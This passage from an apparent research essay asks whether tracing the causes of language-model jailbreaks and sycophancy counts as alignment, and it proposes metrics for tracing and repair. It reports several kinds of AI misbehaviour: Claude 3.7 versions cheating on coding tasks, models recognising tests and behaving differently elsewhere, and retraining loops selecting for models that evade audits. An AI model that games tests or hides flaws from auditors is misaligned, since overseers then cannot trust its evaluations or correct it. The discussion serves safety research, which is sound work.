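The best case for diagnosis comes from the work on deception. The best human idea and the best agent method were both based on the assumption that the model knew the right answer and that pressure from the user changed what it reported. The human proposal cited an experiment on the same model, Gemma-2-2B, in which copying activations from a plain prompt into a pressured one raised resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. Both repairs therefore trained the model to give its unpressured answer under pressure. The agent's version closed 82% of the gap. The diagnosis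 may well have helped, but the study did not compare this method with one based on a mistaken diagnosis.

In an experiment on sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the literature survey and 20.7% when they didn't. This is weak evidence that background knowledge helps, because each figure comes from a single run, repeated runs differed by more than 8.7 points, and the survey contained recipes as well as causes.

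As with the rewritten training examples, a successful repair is poor evidence of the cause. In another sycophancy experiment, agents limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when they could add one term to the training objective that kept the model close to a chosen set of predictions. The improvement doesn't show that the model became sycophantic because that term was missing.

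Choosing the tests also involved some diagnosis. Chen and colleagues say that one kind of failure can have several mechanisms and that a repair for one may not work for another, so they chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the visible ones. The results show that a repair can carry over to new examples of a known problem, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would work on a jailbreak with a different mechanism.

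### The case for training failures away

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that simple interventions work very well. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he writes that Anthropic's new training data reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. His account doesn't mention tracing where the behaviour came from.

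Others argue that developers have enough time to learn from failures. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that because models improve smoothly and cost a great deal to build, no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. On this view, missing a cause is tolerable because the failure will show up again and developers can retrain the model.

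But Leike also gives an example where the cause mattered. Anthropic found that one dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware that it was being tested, and removed that dataset. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. He doesn't report a controlled comparison, so the removal may not explain all of the improvement. Still, training the model to behave well in tests could have made this problem worse, since a model that recognizes tests can pass them and behave differently elsewhere.

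Repairing jailbreaks carries a similar risk. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* points out that companies have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to stop jailbreaks, yet people keep finding new ones. Repeated repairs may be removing individual symptoms of a general weakness. They may also be making each new jailbreak harder to find, so jailbreaks could persist despite real progress. Investigators can't distinguish these possibilities by counting successful attacks unless they also measure the effort each one took.

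Making a model refuse more often is an easy way to hide harmful behaviour without fixing its cause. Chen and colleagues ran a larger search on a 32-billion-parameter model, scoring ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. The best method that passed every check closed 9.4% of the gap on giving harmful help. A rejected method closed 43.2%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the check for excessive refusals. Without that check, the search would have chosen a model that looked much safer partly because it refused more often.

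Training also depends on someone noticing the failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists human raters' ability to recognize good performance among the assumptions behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leike says current work is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. In Transformer's article, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research share his concern about models that are smarter than people. Tracing causes would not solve this problem, because investigators also need a known failure to start from.

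### Standards close to moderate alignment

"Moderately aligned" has no established definition. The forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but that overall judgment doesn't depend on whether anyone can trace their failures. Three other proposals come closer to a definition, but each leaves out part of the standard.

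Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes the closest procedure, which is to audit a model several times during fine-tuning, using many different methods. If an audit finds a warning sign, developers "quickly, approximately" identify the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. The diagnosis only has to be good enough to help them treat the cause rather than mask the first symptoms. Training records, earlier checkpoints and influence functions could provide clues. Developers continue to monitor the model after release.

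The essay is mainly about models that might sabotage their developers' work, so applying it to jailbreaks extends its argument. In its example of a real repair, Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic also warns that repeating the loop creates selection pressure. Developers keep retraining until a model passes, and the one that passes may be good at evading the audits. An invented example shows why diagnosis matters here. Suppose that the audits catch 90% of flawed models and pass every sound one. Let s be the chance that a round of retraining produces a sound model. If developers stop at the first model that passes, the chance that it is flawed is

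(1 − s) × 0.1 / [ s + (1 − s) × 0.1 ]

If a good diagnosis gives each repair a 50% chance of working (s), a model that passes the audit has about a 9% chance of still being flawed. If developers are mostly guessing and s is 5%, that chance rises to about 66%, and it takes an average of seven attempts to get a pass. The audits are equally good in both cases, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the flaw is gone when repairs rarely work. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a hidden flaw that survives one round of retraining may well survive the next.

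*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) grades how hard alignment could be, not how aligned a particular model is. Each level corresponds to a technique that would be enough to align very powerful AI. At level 1, alignment happens more or less by default, and at level 2, human feedback is enough. From level 4 onwards, good behaviour in tests is no longer sufficient evidence of alignment. Level 6 adds tools that examine the model's internals. At level 7, models defeat those tools too, so researchers deliberately leave the bad behaviour in place and study why it arises.

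The scale measures how difficult alignment is, so it doesn't provide a middle grade for models. A model could be badly aligned on an easy problem or well aligned on a hard one. The scale also helps explain the disagreement about causes. If the real difficulty is level 2 or 3, training away whatever misbehaviour appears should mostly work. At level 7, the same practice would destroy evidence that researchers need. Nobody knows which level applies to future models, and the follow-up post *How difficult is AI Alignment?* says alignment also becomes harder to verify at higher levels.

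The third proposal, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). It argues that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, tracing a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. It describes three layers of safety techniques, based on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. The middle, "intervenable" layer calls for each step of a model's inference to be traceable and verifiable, so that people can monitor the reasoning and change it as it happens.

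That sounds stricter than moderate alignment, but Yang and colleagues also put reinforcement learning from human feedback in this layer, and that method traces nothing. Even perfectly traceable inference would show only how the finished model produced an answer, not which preference pairs caused the failure in OLMo 2. Whether a particular jailbreak would have failed with different training data is a counterfactual question, which belongs to their third layer. Yang and colleagues propose the framework in a position paper and leave testing it to future work.

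### Is traceability a kind of alignment?

Under the definition tested here, neither repair nor diagnosis alone makes a model moderately aligned. A model that improves after 150 blind attempts doesn't qualify because nobody has found the causes of its failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku wouldn't qualify based on its attribution graphs either, because Lindsey and colleagues explained part of a jailbreak but didn't repair the model.

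The best argument for requiring both diagnosis and repair is that a cause in the development process can remain after a model is replaced, as the goblins' return in GPT-5.5 suggests. A developer who knows the cause can remove it before training the next model. The counterargument is that developers can rerun a repair method on each new model if it takes few resources, and the methods found by Chen's agents did work on larger models. But the study didn't test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which a reward signal could undo them.

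A more basic objection is that traceability isn't a property of the model alone. Suppose there are two identical copies of a model, but the training data has been kept for only one. Both give the same answers to every prompt, but supervisors can trace failures to the data only for the copy whose data was kept. It seems odd to call that copy better aligned. "Moderately correctable" would be more accurate, and it would describe the model together with its records and the people responsible for it.

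Correctability is still worth having, but it can't replace a limit on the harm done before the repair. If a jailbreak gives someone instructions for a serious weapon, finding the cause a week later doesn't take the instructions back. A model might also have flaws that nobody has noticed, and judging it only by whether known flaws can be corrected would leave these out. Calling a correctable model moderately aligned would be reasonable only if its worst undiscovered failures were unlikely or other safeguards could contain them.

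### What a model would have to show

The standard can be tested once a developer commits to three measurements in advance. Any pass mark is a choice, and it should be much stricter for jailbreaks that could cause severe harm.

The first is the share of jailbreaks traced. People who don't know which failures the tracing tools handle well should choose the sample, since published examples are often the successes. A jailbreak should count as traced only if the suspected cause passes a counterfactual test, with a random control, across a class of jailbreaks that the investigators defined beforehand. If investigators trace 40 out of 50, the share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, so a claim of near-complete coverage needs a larger sample.

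The second is the time from the first report to a working repair. If people report 20 jailbreaks a month and each takes four months to trace and repair, about 80 will be open at any time. Cutting the delay to two weeks would reduce that to about nine. A developer could use a quick block while looking for the cause, as long as it records the dates of the block and the repair separately. The slowest cases matter as well as the average, particularly if they are the most dangerous.

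The third question is whether the repair holds against new variants. Rewording the original prompt is too easy a test. Investigators should keep whole families of attacks out of the repair process to use as tests, and let attackers adapt after the repair. They should also check that the model still answers harmless requests and keeps its ordinary abilities, and test again after any further training. A fair comparison would give a second team the same budget to repair the model without knowing the cause. If the second team's repairs last just as long, tracing has added little to safety in that case, however good the explanation is.

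All three measurements cover only jailbreaks that someone has found. Two independent teams could estimate how many they have missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 jailbreaks, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, of which the teams have found 58. If investigators trace 45 of those, that is 78% of the known jailbreaks but only about 45% of the estimated total. The real share is probably lower, because both teams tend to find the easy jailbreaks, which makes the estimated total too small.
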